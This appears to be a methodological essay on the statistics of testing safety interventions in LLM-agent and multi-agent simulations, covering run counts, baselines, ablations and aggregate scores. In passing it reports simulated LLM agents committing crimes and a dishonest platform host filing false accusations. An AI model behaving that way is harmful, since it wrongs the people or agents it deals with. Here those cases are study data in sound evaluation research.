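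Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated thousands of experiments for several tests and distributions. For bell-shaped scores and an effect size of d = 1, the t-test detected the effect in 28% of experiments with five seeds, 56% with ten and 87% with 20. They recommend 5 to 10 seeds for d = 2, about 20 for d = 1 and 100 for d = 0.5, though 100 is more than necessary because their tables jump from 50 seeds to 100.

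They also ran two real algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah. The difference in mean score corresponded to a d of 0.93. They estimated that 10 to 15 runs were needed, although their tables for bell-shaped scores suggest nearer 20.

The choice of test matters most with very few runs. With three runs per condition, the Mann-Whitney test cannot reach significance at the usual 0.05 level, however large the effect. The test compares only the ranks of the scores, and six scores can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1.

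More runs also don't always prevent false positives when the data are skewed. When one condition had a skewed distribution, with a few very high values, even the t-tests gave false positives about 10% of the time at any sample size. Counts of harm in agent societies can be very skewed. In one condition of the fourth CoordX World study, one run had 93 refused crime attempts, and the other four had between 4 and 14. Colas and colleagues recommend the Welch test with a stricter threshold, such as 1%, which requires more runs.

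For LLM agents, Bjarnason and colleagues used 60,000 coding attempts to calculate how many runs a comparison needs. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, each agent needs 36 runs of the whole benchmark to detect a 1-point improvement and 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement. Their numbers for large effects are too low because their formula omits the small-sample correction. For a 5-point improvement, they list two runs per agent, but a t-test with two runs each would detect it only about 45% of the time. For 10 points, they list a single run, which is not enough to estimate the variation.

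### Two sanction regimes in CoordX World

Hyland-Wood and colleagues used five runs per condition to compare their two sanction regimes, one in which proof of a reported crime depended on chance and one in which it came from a signed record. Study 2 produced these crime counts:

| Seed | Record proof | Chance proof | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 21 | +102 |
| 1 | 89 | 68 | +21 |
| 2 | 13 | 46 | −33 |
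| 3 | 33 | 67 | −34 |
| 4 | 2 | 65 | −63 |

The study preregistered the hypothesis that record proof would lead to fewer crimes in at least three of the five pairs. Record proof did so in exactly three, and the study reports that the hypothesis held at the threshold.

Requiring success in at least three of five pairs is too easy a criterion to meet. If the two regimes were equally good, each pair would be like a coin toss, and the probability of three or more successes would be (10 + 5 + 1)/32, or 50%. Requiring success in all five pairs would reduce that to 3%, but then a regime with an 80% chance of doing better in each pair would pass only 33% of the time. No criterion based on counting successes in five pairs can keep the rates of both false positives and missed improvements low.

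Counting pairs also ignores the size of the differences. The differences average −1.4 crimes per run with a standard deviation of 65.3, which gives a 95% interval of −1.4 ± 2.78 × 65.3/√5, or about −82 to +80. Chance proof averaged 53 crimes per run, so the data are compatible with record proof ending crime or more than doubling it.

Sharing seeds didn't narrow the interval. The correlation between the two columns is −0.55, so the paired interval is wider than an unpaired one, which would run from about −59 to +56. Five pairs are too few to show that the true correlation is negative, but there was little reason to expect a strong positive one, since the seed didn't control the language model.

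The comparison would have needed about 49 pairs of runs to have 80% power to detect a halving of crimes, which is about 27 fewer per run (d<sub>z</sub> = 0.41). This estimate is rough because the standard deviation comes from only five differences.

In Study 2, agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did. Study 3 let them report from anywhere, and there were fewer crimes under record proof in four of the five pairs, with 118 crimes in total against 154. If the two regimes were equally good, record proof would have fewer crimes in four or more pairs 19% of the time (6 in 32). This is stronger evidence than Study 2 gave, but still weak. Across both studies, record proof had fewer crimes in seven of ten pairs, and equally good regimes would produce seven or more 17% of the time.

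Hyland-Wood and colleagues rightly call their analysis "descriptive only, with no significance tests" and warn that other runs could reverse a close result such as the one in Study 2. But their claim that with the best available proof "deterrence reduced crime but did not stop it" goes beyond the evidence. Study 3 had no condition without sanctions, and in Study 2 both sanction regimes had more crimes than the baseline.

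Study 1, with three runs per setting, shows how misleading averages over so few runs can be. In some settings, the program refused crimes only after the agents had used up a budget. The agents committed an average of 12.3 crimes per run with a budget of 30 times the Australian crime rate, but only 5.3 with a budget of 100 times the rate. A looser limit is unlikely to have reduced crime, so this difference is probably due to chance.

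### One run per model in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues report that the numbers varied between runs of their five worlds while the general character of each world stayed the same, but they don't say how many times they ran each one. They released logs only for the representative runs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe the study as one run per model.

A single run can show that an outcome is possible, so one run in which a safety measure fails is enough to refute the claim that it always works. The Grok world, for example, showed that written rules do not always keep ten agents from violence.

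One run per model can't show that the model caused the outcome, because the difference between two single runs combines any effect of the model with luck. Suppose every town had an even chance of dying out, whichever model its agents used. Exactly two of the four single-model towns would then die out 6 times in 16, so the deaths of the Grok and GPT-5-mini towns would be unremarkable. But if each model had been run three times, and its town had either died out every time or survived every time, the probability of that result under the same assumption would be 1 in 256. Akkil and colleagues may well have evidence this strong, but readers can't tell without the number of repeats and their results.

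A single run can be very misleading. In three baseline runs of the rebuilt town with a newer Grok model and identical rules, Hyland-Wood and colleagues counted between 0 and 33 crimes in each. Someone who saw only the run without crimes could have concluded that Grok agents are peaceful.

Akkil and colleagues describe their observations as illustrations, not causal claims about the models. But they define their crime measure so that a high count under identical rules is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions", which leaves out chance as an explanation. Fortune's headline has a similar problem, because the 180 crimes that Angelo attributes to Grok come from one run. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* calls the reliance on single runs a critical limitation of earlier work.

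### Cost and the length of runs

Researchers usually defend small samples by citing cost. In Study 3 of CoordX World, one run reached its $10 spending limit after 43 of its 48 simulated hours, and the researchers raised the limit to $14 so that such runs could finish. Study 2's runs were 50% longer, so $21 each is a reasonable guess. At that price, the 49 pairs of runs that Study 2 needed to detect a halving of crime would cost about $2,000. That seems affordable for many research groups, though larger simulations cost more. Bjarnason and colleagues, whose attempts used 25.58 billion tokens, acknowledge that repeated runs are a burden for academic groups.

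Time can be a tighter limit. Each world in the Emergence study ran for 15 days of real time, although several can run in parallel. Researchers also can't count on adding runs later. By the time Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town, the Grok model from the original study was no longer available.

Akkil and colleagues argue for long runs because drift, coalitions and shared norms take time to develop. If a harm appears only after ten days, three-day runs will miss it, however many there are. The CoordX World studies ran into this problem. In Study 3, eight sanctions were not followed by another crime from the same agent, but seven of them came in the last two hours of a run, when the agents had hardly any time left to reoffend.

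A longer run is still only one observation. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify early differences, and if they do, long simulations need more repeats than short ones. Researchers should make each run only as long as the claim requires and use the remaining budget for repeats. Akkil and colleagues report that their worlds clearly diverged within the first week. If that holds up, researchers could compare conditions with many one-week simulations and continue a few of them to look for late effects.

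Runs with scripted agents may take so little compute that researchers can do too many. *When is Enough Enough?* (2026) argues that significance tests are mostly inappropriate for simulations because any slight difference becomes significant with enough runs, and it proposes a stopping point for the number of runs instead. This is a good objection to reporting p-values alone, but power analysis is still useful. Researchers who have decided in advance that they care about a fall of three false descriptions can stop once they have enough runs to detect it, and ignore a statistically significant fall of 0.01.

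### Stopping early without cheating

Researchers can save runs by checking the results as they come in, but they need a rule for when to stop. If they keep adding a few runs and testing at the 5% level until the result is significant, each test adds to the risk of a false positive. With five equally spaced tests, that risk rises to about 14%.

A simple remedy is to divide the 5% between a fixed number of tests. In the second-hand market, the researchers could plan ten runs per condition and test at 2.5%. If the result is not significant, they would add ten more per condition and test all 20 at 2.5%. The total probability of a false positive then stays at or below 5%. They must choose the number of tests, the thresholds and the maximum number of runs before they see any results.

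*AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) offers a more efficient procedure for comparing learning algorithms. It typically starts with five runs of each algorithm and checks how often randomly reassigning the scores between the algorithms would produce a difference as large as the observed one. If the evidence is insufficient, it adds five more runs of each and tests again, up to a maximum set in advance. The thresholds for declaring a difference account for the repeated tests and for comparisons between more than two algorithms.

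In one demonstration with a maximum of 30 runs, five runs each were enough to distinguish SAC from PPO, another learning algorithm, on HalfCheetah. On the Hopper robot, it took ten runs to show that SAC outperformed two other algorithms, and the test had found no difference between SAC and PPO when it reached the maximum. That result doesn't establish that SAC and PPO perform equally on Hopper, although Mathieu and colleagues describe them that way.

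Their survey of papers from ICML 2022, a leading machine learning conference, shows why they wanted such a procedure. Of 18 papers that used this family of simulated robots, 11 used three to five runs and only three used more than ten. Scores often clustered around several values, so their test doesn't assume a bell curve. With few runs, the procedure controls the risk of declaring two identical distributions different, but not the risk of declaring two equal averages different. An intervention that made the number of crimes more variable without changing the average could therefore produce a significant result.

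Costs can also end a run early, which can bias a comparison if one condition is more expensive. When the record-proof run in Study 3 hit its cost limit, Hyland-Wood and colleagues first decided to count crimes in each pair only up to the last hour both runs had reached. They then repeated three record-proof runs with a higher limit and reported the incomplete ones as well. They found that neither change affected whether their hypothesis held.

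## What the intervention is compared with

More runs make the estimate of a difference more precise, but what the difference means depends on the baseline. In the second-hand market, the fine prevented about five false descriptions per run compared with no enforcement. If a one-line warning in the prompt would have prevented four of them, the fine prevents only about one more than the warning would.

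### What each baseline can show

| Baseline | Example in the second-hand market | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | The same market without checks or fines | Does the intervention change anything? |
| Sham intervention | Checks that never lead to a fine, or an equally long prompt about parcel sizes | Does the content matter, or only the extra text and activity? |
| Simplest rule that might work | One sentence telling sellers to describe goods truthfully | Is the extra machinery worth having? |
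| Best existing method, tuned with equal effort | A reputation score for sellers, adjusted in as many trial runs as the fine | Does the intervention improve on what people could already use? |
| Intervention with one part removed | Fines only after a complaint, without random checks | Which part produces the effect? |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a baseline an experimental control. It warns that a weak baseline can make a mediocre method look better than it is, and that an unfair one can make a good method look weak.

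Researchers can rarely run all five baselines, so they should choose the ones that test their claim. A company deciding whether to adopt the fine mainly needs to know whether a warning would work as well. A researcher who wants to explain the fine's effect needs the sham and the version with a part removed.

Almost every study should include a condition without the intervention, because two versions of an intervention can both make things worse. In the second CoordX World study, both sanction regimes had more crimes than the baseline. The increase came from Anchor, the agent whose profile calls for conflict, which committed 152 crimes in the five baseline runs and about 250 under each sanction regime. Crimes by the other nine agents fell from 39 in the baseline to 18 when proof depended on chance and 9 when it came from the signed record. Five runs per condition are too few to establish either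 change, but neither would have been visible without the baseline.

### When "no intervention" is not neutral

De Curtò and de Zarzà report a 14.9% gain for CMAG over a procedure that picks the most manipulative option on offer. In their simulation, the LLM consistently wrote a moral appeal with factual claims. In all ten rounds, the unconstrained procedure instead chose a fear-based policy that the researchers had added, because the simulator predicts that fear will produce the most cooperation. This condition shows what an optimiser does with harmful options and no limits. To find out what the LLM does without governance, the researchers would have had to apply the LLM's own policy in every round.

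The paper also had no condition in which nobody tried to influence the agents. Such a condition might have scored about as well as the unconstrained procedure, which scored 0.645. About 65% of agents cooperated at the start, and under the paper's formula, agents not exposed to influence keep full autonomy. If integrity and fairness also stayed near 1, the score would be about 0.65.

The score could be higher if cooperation rises on its own. According to the published equation, agents' exposure under CMAG directly raises their chance of cooperating by only about one percentage point. Most of the rise from 65% to 77% must therefore come from changes in the agents' dispositions, and readers can't tell whether those changes required CMAG's policies.

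The 40.2% loss of welfare that Aiersilan and Savitt attribute to strict governance comes from comparing two economies that differ in more than their rules. The baseline economy has three honest agents, one opportunist and one deceiver. The strict economy adds a second opportunist and an adversarial agent. In the strict economy, a beneficial interaction also gains 2.5 instead of 2, and a harmful one loses 1.5 instead of 1. Welfare is summed over all agents, so it also depends on how many there are. Welfare per agent is 57% lower in the strict economy, but this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the rules either. Toxicity was 0.300 in both economies, which Aiersilan and Savitt interpret as a lack of safety benefit. It could equally mean that the strict rules kept a more dangerous population as safe as a milder one.

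CoordX World has a different problem, because Hyland-Wood and colleagues adjusted the baseline until it produced enough crime. In the original town, criminals gained nothing of value from crime. Before the second study, the researchers planned to try three levels of reward for crime and use the lowest that led to at least ten crimes per simulated day, which turned out to be the highest of the three. They also lowered the reward for hugs, kisses and flirting below the reward for crime.

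Such tuning makes sense because nobody can measure a fall in crime in a town without crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also fixed the rule before the pilot runs and published the pilots. But the number of crimes an intervention prevents in this town is weak evidence of how many it would prevent elsewhere.

### Equal cost and sham interventions

Many interventions for LLM agents add model calls, for example by having a second agent review each message or several agents debate a decision. Extra calls can improve results without any review or debate. A majority vote among five independent answers from one model is often more accurate than a single answer.

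Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine published studies containing 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. The lead disappeared in 53 of them when the baseline was instead a set of independent answers from the same model. Most of those 53 leads were small enough to be noise. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the share of leads that disappear may be lower in the wider literature.

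One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, shows that the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. Across 14 pairs of models and tests, a single answer was correct 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five answers 74.7%. Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but about 3 points lower than a vote. The vote also took less computation, because it used only the answers that the agents gave before the debate began.

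Two systems rarely use exactly the same resources, but Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that they often don't need to. A baseline that does at least as well with no more resources is enough to reject the claim that communication helped. To support the claim, the multi-agent system must beat a baseline that used at least as many resources. For a safety review by a second agent, the baseline could be the first agent checking its own message with the same number of tokens.

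Other recent comparisons found similar results. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used an automated search to improve both a single agent and a team with separate roles. With the same number of model calls, the team scored 0.112 higher than the unimproved agent and the improved single agent scored 0.097 higher. The difference of 0.015 was well within noise (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times the computation, the team only tied with the single agent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave both sides the same number of reasoning tokens and found that single agents did at least as well on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

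These studies measure accuracy, and safety interventions may behave differently. A second agent can have information the first lacks, or be harder for an attacker to reach. But comparing a team of reviewers with one unreviewed agent doesn't separate these advantages from the effect of extra computation.

A sham intervention goes further by keeping the cost and form of the real one while removing its content. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this on a task in which five agents choose between four options. Each agent sees shared evidence that favours a wrong option and a part of the private evidence that favours the right one, so the group has to pool what it knows. In the sham debate, each message came from a different problem, cut or repeated to match the length of the real one. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Its real debates reached the right answer in 18.2% of cases, which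 looks very different depending on the baseline:

| Baseline | Correct answers | Real debate compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among 30 answers, each based on partial evidence | 1.0% | +17 points |
| Vote among five such answers | 7.7% | +11 points |
| Sham debate | 24.8% | −7 points |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | −7 points |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | −74 points |

Debate looks very effective compared with a vote that uses almost the same amount of compute. But the comparison with sham debates, in which agents received irrelevant messages, suggests that the agents gained nothing from what their peers told them. In the transcripts, real messages reinforced a shared mistake, while irrelevant ones often led agents to abandon it. When all four peers named the wrong option, an agent that had also chosen it changed its mind 4% of the time in real debates and 63% of the time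 in sham ones. The sham was an imperfect control because it matched the real debate's number of characters but used 48% more tokens.

CoordX World could have used a similar control. In the third study, there were fewer crimes when the signed record proved every reported crime than when proof depended on chance. But the agents in the first condition were also told that "a reported crime is always proven", while those in the second were told only that it might be. The agents may have responded to the announcement, the proof or both, as Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge. They propose adding one condition with certain proof and the weaker statement, and another with uncertain proof and the stronger statement, which would require lying to the agents. The fourth study didn't have this problem because all conditions had the same prompt.

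### The simplest rule that might work

The plain filter in the CMAG experiment is a much more informative baseline than the unconstrained procedure. CMAG scored 14.9% higher than the unconstrained procedure but only 1.1% higher than the filter in the main run, and 1.5% higher than the filter on average over five seeds, so the filter alone accounts for most of the improvement. The comparison with the filter makes the result less striking, but CMAG could still be useful because its extra steps may add little overhead.

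An even simpler rule, a limit on intensity alone, might have done as well as the filter. In CMAG's main run, the filter rejected 23 of the 60 candidate policies, and all 23 exceeded its intensity limit. Some of them also broke the filter's bans on fear or misleading claims, but those bans rejected no additional candidates. Candidates that made misleading claims within the intensity limit would have tested whether the other rules add anything.

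Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared their protocol with a simple alternative in the fourth CoordX World study. They note that a central log and an ordinary filter on the crime tools could have produced the results of their first three studies. In the fourth, one organisation ran such a platform for all the agents. When this host was honest, there were no crimes in five runs, the same as with the protocol's shared record. The shared record was better only when the host cheated. The dishonest host let its own agents commit crimes and obtained sanctions for all 55 of its false accusations against innocent agents. With the shared record, none of the same 55 accusations led to a sanction. The comparison supports the protocol only where the parties can't trust a central host, which is a more useful finding than a general claim that it prevents crime.

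### Undertuned baselines

The best existing method is a fair baseline only if researchers tune it well. Learning algorithms have many settings, such as the learning rate and the length of the exploration period, and researchers naturally spend more time tuning their own method, which makes the existing one look worse than it is.

The best-documented case in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is QMIX, an algorithm for training teams of agents. Each agent has a network that estimates the value of its possible actions, and another network combines these estimates into a value for the team. QMIX requires that a higher estimate for one agent never lowers the team's value. If each agent picks the action with its highest estimate, the team's combined action therefore also has the highest estimated value. Several later algorithms relaxed this requirement, and their papers reported better results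 than QMIX on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small video game battles.

Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that the papers had also changed many details of the implementation. They kept the QMIX algorithm and tuned its settings, with dramatic effects on the hardest maps:

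| Map | QMIX win rate before tuning | Tuned for each map | One group of settings for all maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 6h vs 8z | 0% | 93% | 84% |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 3% | 93% | 75% |

Some single changes made a large difference. On the corridor map, changing the method for updating the networks raised the win rate from near zero to near 100%. On 6h vs 8z, extending the exploration period from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate by 38 percentage points, but training collapsed with a million steps. The last column of the table is the fairer measure of QMIX, because settings chosen separately for each map can exploit that map's peculiarities.

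Hu and colleagues then gave the later algorithms the same kind of search. Across nine hard maps, QMIX won 94.9% of battles on average, and three later algorithms of the same family won between 90.5% and 92.7%. VDN, an older and simpler method that adds up the agents' estimates, averaged 91.2% and won 98% on the corridor map, where earlier work had reported 0%. With five training runs per algorithm, these small differences don't establish that QMIX is the best of the group, but the newer methods no longer had an advantage.

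Holding algorithms to the same limits on network size and training can also make a comparison unfair. To make the algorithms comparable, Hu and colleagues shrank one network in LICA, another competitor, from about 30 million parameters to 389,000. They also trained LICA for 10 million steps, whereas its original experiments used 64 million. Its average win rate of 29.2% may reflect these limits as much as the quality of the algorithm.

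Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, showed that simple methods can also be underrated. PPO is a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and many researchers considered it too inefficient for multi-agent problems. With careful settings, it matched or beat more complex methods in most of their tests. Yu and colleagues tuned QMIX with a search of the same size as the one for PPO, but on the map 6h vs 8z their QMIX won only 9.4% of battles, while the best version of PPO won 88.3%. Hu and colleagues reached 84% with QMIX on the same map, so much of the gap probably came from QMIX's settings, since a search of equal size can still leave out the setting that matters.

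Simple baselines have also become less common in papers. *How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub et al., 2023) reviewed 29 MARL papers from 2022 and found a decline in the use of independent learners, agents that each learn only from their own experience. It cites *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis et al., 2020) as evidence that independent learners help to show the trade-offs of newer methods. In offline MARL, where agents learn from recorded data, *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL through Standardised Baselines* (Formanek, Tilbury et al., 2024) found that well-implemented simple baselines often substantially outperformed more sophisticated algorithms.

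Tuning can also produce an apparent safety gain. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed only the training settings and improved cooperation by 53%, robustness to disturbances by 35% and recovery from them by 60%. A new safety method with good settings could therefore beat an old method with default settings by a wide margin even if the new method itself had no effect. The better settings also raised the robustness of ERNIE, an existing method for making agents robust, by 66% on average.

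### What equal tuning requires

The amount of tuning matters even when the settings have no effect, because the best of many noisy results looks good by chance. Suppose the market's researchers try ten sizes of fine, none of which works, with five runs each. The standard deviation between runs is 4.06, so each average has a standard error of 4.06/√5 ≈ 1.8. The best of ten such averages lies about 1.54 standard errors below the true value, so the best fine would appear to prevent 2.8 false descriptions per run, more than half of the measured effect of five. If the researchers try only one wording of the warning, selection doesn't inflate its measured effect in this way.

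Researchers can remove this bias by choosing the size of the fine with one set of seeds and comparing it with the baseline on another. *TANDEM* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents that have different information, does this well. An automated search tuned the new method and every baseline with the same budget, and the final results come from seeds that the search never used. Equal effort doesn't always mean trials of equal length. Trials of some baselines lasted 300 episodes instead of 100 because those algorithms take longer to start learning.

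Methods with different settings can't share a search grid. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tuned three algorithms on the same grid with five seeds per combination, and a fourth on its own grid with three seeds. A paper should at least state how many combinations and runs each method received. For LLM agents, this includes the number of prompts the researchers tried before choosing one, which is easy to leave out.

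### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes one part of an intervention and keeps everything else the same. Aiersilan and Savitt ran ablations in their strict economy, with the same agents and payoffs throughout. These are much better evidence about the rules than the comparison behind their headline:

| Version of the strict economy | Welfare | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All rules | 108.50 | 0.300 |
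| No transaction tax | 136.15 | 0.294 |
| No audits | 111.89 | 0.299 |
| No fading of reputations | 117.72 | 0.292 |
| Circuit breaker set to a high threshold | 146.99 | 0.327 |

The tax lowered welfare by 20%, from 136.15 to 108.50, and showed no sign of improving safety. Audits changed very little. The circuit breaker, which freezes toxic agents, lowered welfare the most, but it also reduced toxicity by about 8%. That reduction contradicts the paper's headline claim that strict governance does not improve safety.

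The evidence for the circuit breaker is still limited. Aiersilan and Savitt tried five thresholds, and only 0.35, the one in the strict economy, lowered toxicity. At 0.20 and 0.50, toxicity was slightly higher than at the highest threshold. The result needs another test with new seeds before anyone relies on it.

The table also lacks the most obvious comparison, the strict economy with all four rules switched off. Adding up the individual effects can't replace it, because the rules interact. For example, a frozen agent doesn't trade, so it pays no tax. Two rules that each prevent the same fraud will both look useless, because removing either one changes nothing. If fraud stops only when both rules are in place, removing either one brings it all back, so each seems responsible for the whole reduction. To separate the effects of two rules, researchers need four conditions: both rules, each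 rule alone, and neither.

An ablation can also remove more than the component it is meant to test. De Curtò and de Zarzà use the plain filter to isolate the benefit of CMAG's more careful choice between permitted policies. But CMAG also multiplies the strength of each policy by 0.7 and makes exposure fade at 0.09 per step instead of 0.06. If exposure is roughly proportional to strength divided by the fading rate, these two changes would cut it by 53%. The more careful choice lowered the average intensity of the selected policies by only 11%. Since lower exposure directly raises the autonomy score, most of CMAG's small lead over the filter may come from the two changes. Applying them to the filter as well would have tested this.

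The first CoordX World study included a version of the protocol that signed every action but refused none. Runs with this version averaged 8.7 crimes, against 12.3 in the baseline. Hyland-Wood and colleagues conclude that a record alone changes nothing. That is plausible, because nobody used the record, but with three runs per condition the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### Harm and lost activity

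An intervention can reduce harm just by reducing activity. Suppose the second-hand market has 300 sales per run, of which 15 involve false descriptions, and a very large fine reduces these to 60 sales and three false descriptions. The number of false descriptions has fallen by 80%, but their share of sales is still 5%. Reporting only the number would make the fine look very successful, reporting only the share would make it look ineffective, and either would hide the loss of 240 sales.

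Random refusal is a useful baseline. A program that blocked 80% of sales at random would also leave about 60 sales and three false descriptions, so the fine did no better than chance at separating honest from dishonest sales. An intervention that targets harm should reduce harm by a larger proportion than it reduces useful activity.

Aiersilan and Savitt average toxicity only over accepted interactions, so their measure doesn't reflect interactions that no longer happen. In their adversarial scenario, hostile agents exploited the others early on, and the economy then shut down, with no interactions in the later periods. Overall toxicity was still 0.308, close to the baseline economy's 0.300, because only the early interactions counted. Periods without interactions have no toxicity value, so the curve for this scenario ends at the shutdown.

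Total welfare doesn't show the shutdown either. It was 110.12 in the adversarial scenario and 108.50 in the strict economy, though one economy collapsed and the other kept trading at a lower level. Readers need the number of accepted interactions in each period to tell the two apart. In one of the paper's smaller experiments, GPT-4o Mini agents in a market with deceptive traders rejected about 73 of 80 possible deals, so an intervention tested there could hardly reduce harm further without ending trade.

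CoordX World shows how agents' deaths can distort a count of crimes. In the first study, the town survived in the baseline run with 33 crimes. In the other two baseline runs, one of which had no crimes, fewer than five of the ten agents were alive at the end. Most of the dead had run out of energy. Because dead agents commit no crimes, an intervention that kept agents alive could raise the number of crimes per run while making the town a better place. The number of crimes divided by the total hours agents were alive would be a fairer measure.

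A fine meant to stop a fraudster's sales can also stop an honest seller's, so studies should report completed work separately for honest agents where the simulation allows it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed four of 39 tools to prevent crime and did not measure what honest agents lost. They cite CaMeL, a defence that protects LLM agents from malicious instructions in the text they read, as an example of such a loss. An agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it.

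## Combining results across configurations

An intervention that beats a fair baseline in one setting may have no effect in another. Researchers therefore often repeat a comparison in several configurations, with different maps, models, languages or numbers of agents, and then combine the results into one figure. That figure depends on which configurations they include, how they weight them and which scale they use.

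Suppose the researchers test the fine in a small second-hand market and a large one. In the small market, false descriptions fall from 15 to 10 per run, and in the large one they rise from 150 to 160. The average over the two markets rises from 82.5 to 85, so the fine looks slightly harmful. But the relative changes are a fall of 33% and a rise of 7%, which average to a fall of 13%, so the fine looks useful. For a company with nine small markets and one large one, the total would fall from 285 to 250. The right calculation depends on where people will use the fine, so researchers can't choose it from the data alone.

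### The tools from reinforcement learning

Many researchers now combine results with tools from *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021). Its main case study was Atari 100k, a test in which a program learns each of 26 video games from two to three hours of play. Most papers reported an algorithm's median score across the games, based on three or five runs. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on every game and found that this median was very noisy. A precise median would take 50 to 100 runs, which few groups have the resources to do, so they looked for methods that work with three to ten runs.

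They start by putting all scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − low reference) / (high reference − low reference)

For Atari games, a normalized score of 0 matches random play and a score of 1 matches an average human. A safety study could set 0 at the harm without the intervention and 1 at no harm. The fine would then score 0.33 in the small market and −0.07 in the large one.

The reference points also act as weights. If a third market had one false description per run in the baseline and three with the fine, its score would be −2. That would pull the average over the three markets down to −0.58, although the fine added only two false descriptions per run in that market. Agarwal and colleagues describe a similar problem with Procgen, a set of 16 games. Papers usually divided each game's score by that of the PPO algorithm, and a few games then dominated the mean. Agarwal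 and colleagues recommend using each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead.

Running each of M configurations N times gives M × N scores. The interquartile mean (IQM) is the average of the middle half of these scores, pooled across all configurations. It is less sensitive to extreme scores than the ordinary mean, which can depend too much on one configuration. For example, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on a single Atari game. The median can hide poor results, since an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. The median also requires far more runs than the IQM to detect a given improvement.

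A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores by plotting, for every threshold t, the share of runs that score above t. An algorithm whose curve is higher everywhere is better at every level of performance, but in practice the curves often cross.

The probability of improvement compares two methods by pairing every run of method X with every run of method Y within each configuration. Each pair scores 1 if X did better, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The average score is the probability for that configuration, and the average across configurations is the final figure. Agarwal and colleagues applied it to published claims of improvement on Procgen. Several of the new methods had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older method, and one had a 40% to 50% chance. The measure ignores the size of an improvement, so gains of 1% and 100% can give the same result.

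All of these figures need a measure of uncertainty, which a stratified bootstrap can provide. From the N runs in each configuration, a program draws N runs at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the IQM or another summary, and repeats both steps 50,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Because this method pools many configurations, it needs fewer runs per configuration than a bootstrap within a single configuration. On Atari 100k, the intervals were reliable from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

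### When the scores count harms

These tools can be dangerously misleading when the worst runs matter most. Suppose each of 20 baseline runs has 5 harms. With an intervention, 17 runs have none and 3 have 40 each.

| Measure | Baseline | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 6 |
| Median | 5 | 0 |
| IQM | 5 | 0 |
| Mean of the worst quarter of runs | 5 | 24 |
| Worst run | 5 | 40 |
| Share of runs with more than 20 harms | 0% | 15% |

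The interquartile mean (IQM) excludes the five runs with the most harms, including all three disasters, so it falls from 5 to 0 while the mean rises from 5 to 6. The bootstrap doesn't reveal the problem, because the 95% interval for the IQM runs from 0 to 4, entirely below the baseline of 5. The probability of improvement is 85%, with an interval from 70% to 100%, so the intervention looks like a clear success on both measures.

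A performance profile shows the difference between the intervention and the baseline by plotting the share of runs with more than t harms, so a lower curve is better. The intervention's curve stays at 15% until t reaches 40, while the baseline's stays at 100% until it drops to zero at 5. The curves cross at 5 because the intervention reduces the share of runs with any harm but increases the share with more than 5 harms. Whether the intervention is better depends on how much worse it is to have 40 harms in one run than 5 harms in each of eight runs.

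Agarwal and colleagues designed the interquartile mean (IQM) to describe typical performance, and they warn that no single measure is enough. Ignoring a few unlucky runs makes sense for a video game, but those runs may be the reason for testing a safety intervention.

The IQM can also drop an entire configuration. Suppose the 20 runs come from four maps with five runs each, and the intervention fails every time on one map. Those five runs are then the five worst, and the IQM discards them. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection, among others, to the usual summaries. The paper splits the Atari 100k games into 13 on which earlier agents had done well compared with humans and 13 on which they had done badly. On the 13 harder games, the agent with the best overall mean, 1.46 times the human level, did worse than every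 other agent in the comparison. Its average on the easier games was 21 times its average on the harder ones. Some gap was inevitable because the paper sorted the games by earlier agents' scores, but the overall mean did not show that the leading agent came last on half the games.

*SUN* (2026) proposes a way for agents to explore. One version of the method collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes. It ranked fifth by median coverage but second by interquartile mean, because the interquartile mean excluded the collapsed runs.

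### Measures that keep the worst outcomes

The simplest alternative is to report the worst configuration alongside the average. Readers can then see whether the fine works in nine markets but doubles fraud in the tenth. But the worst of ten noisy results usually looks worse than it really is, just as the best of ten fines looks better than it really is, so researchers should rerun that configuration with new seeds.

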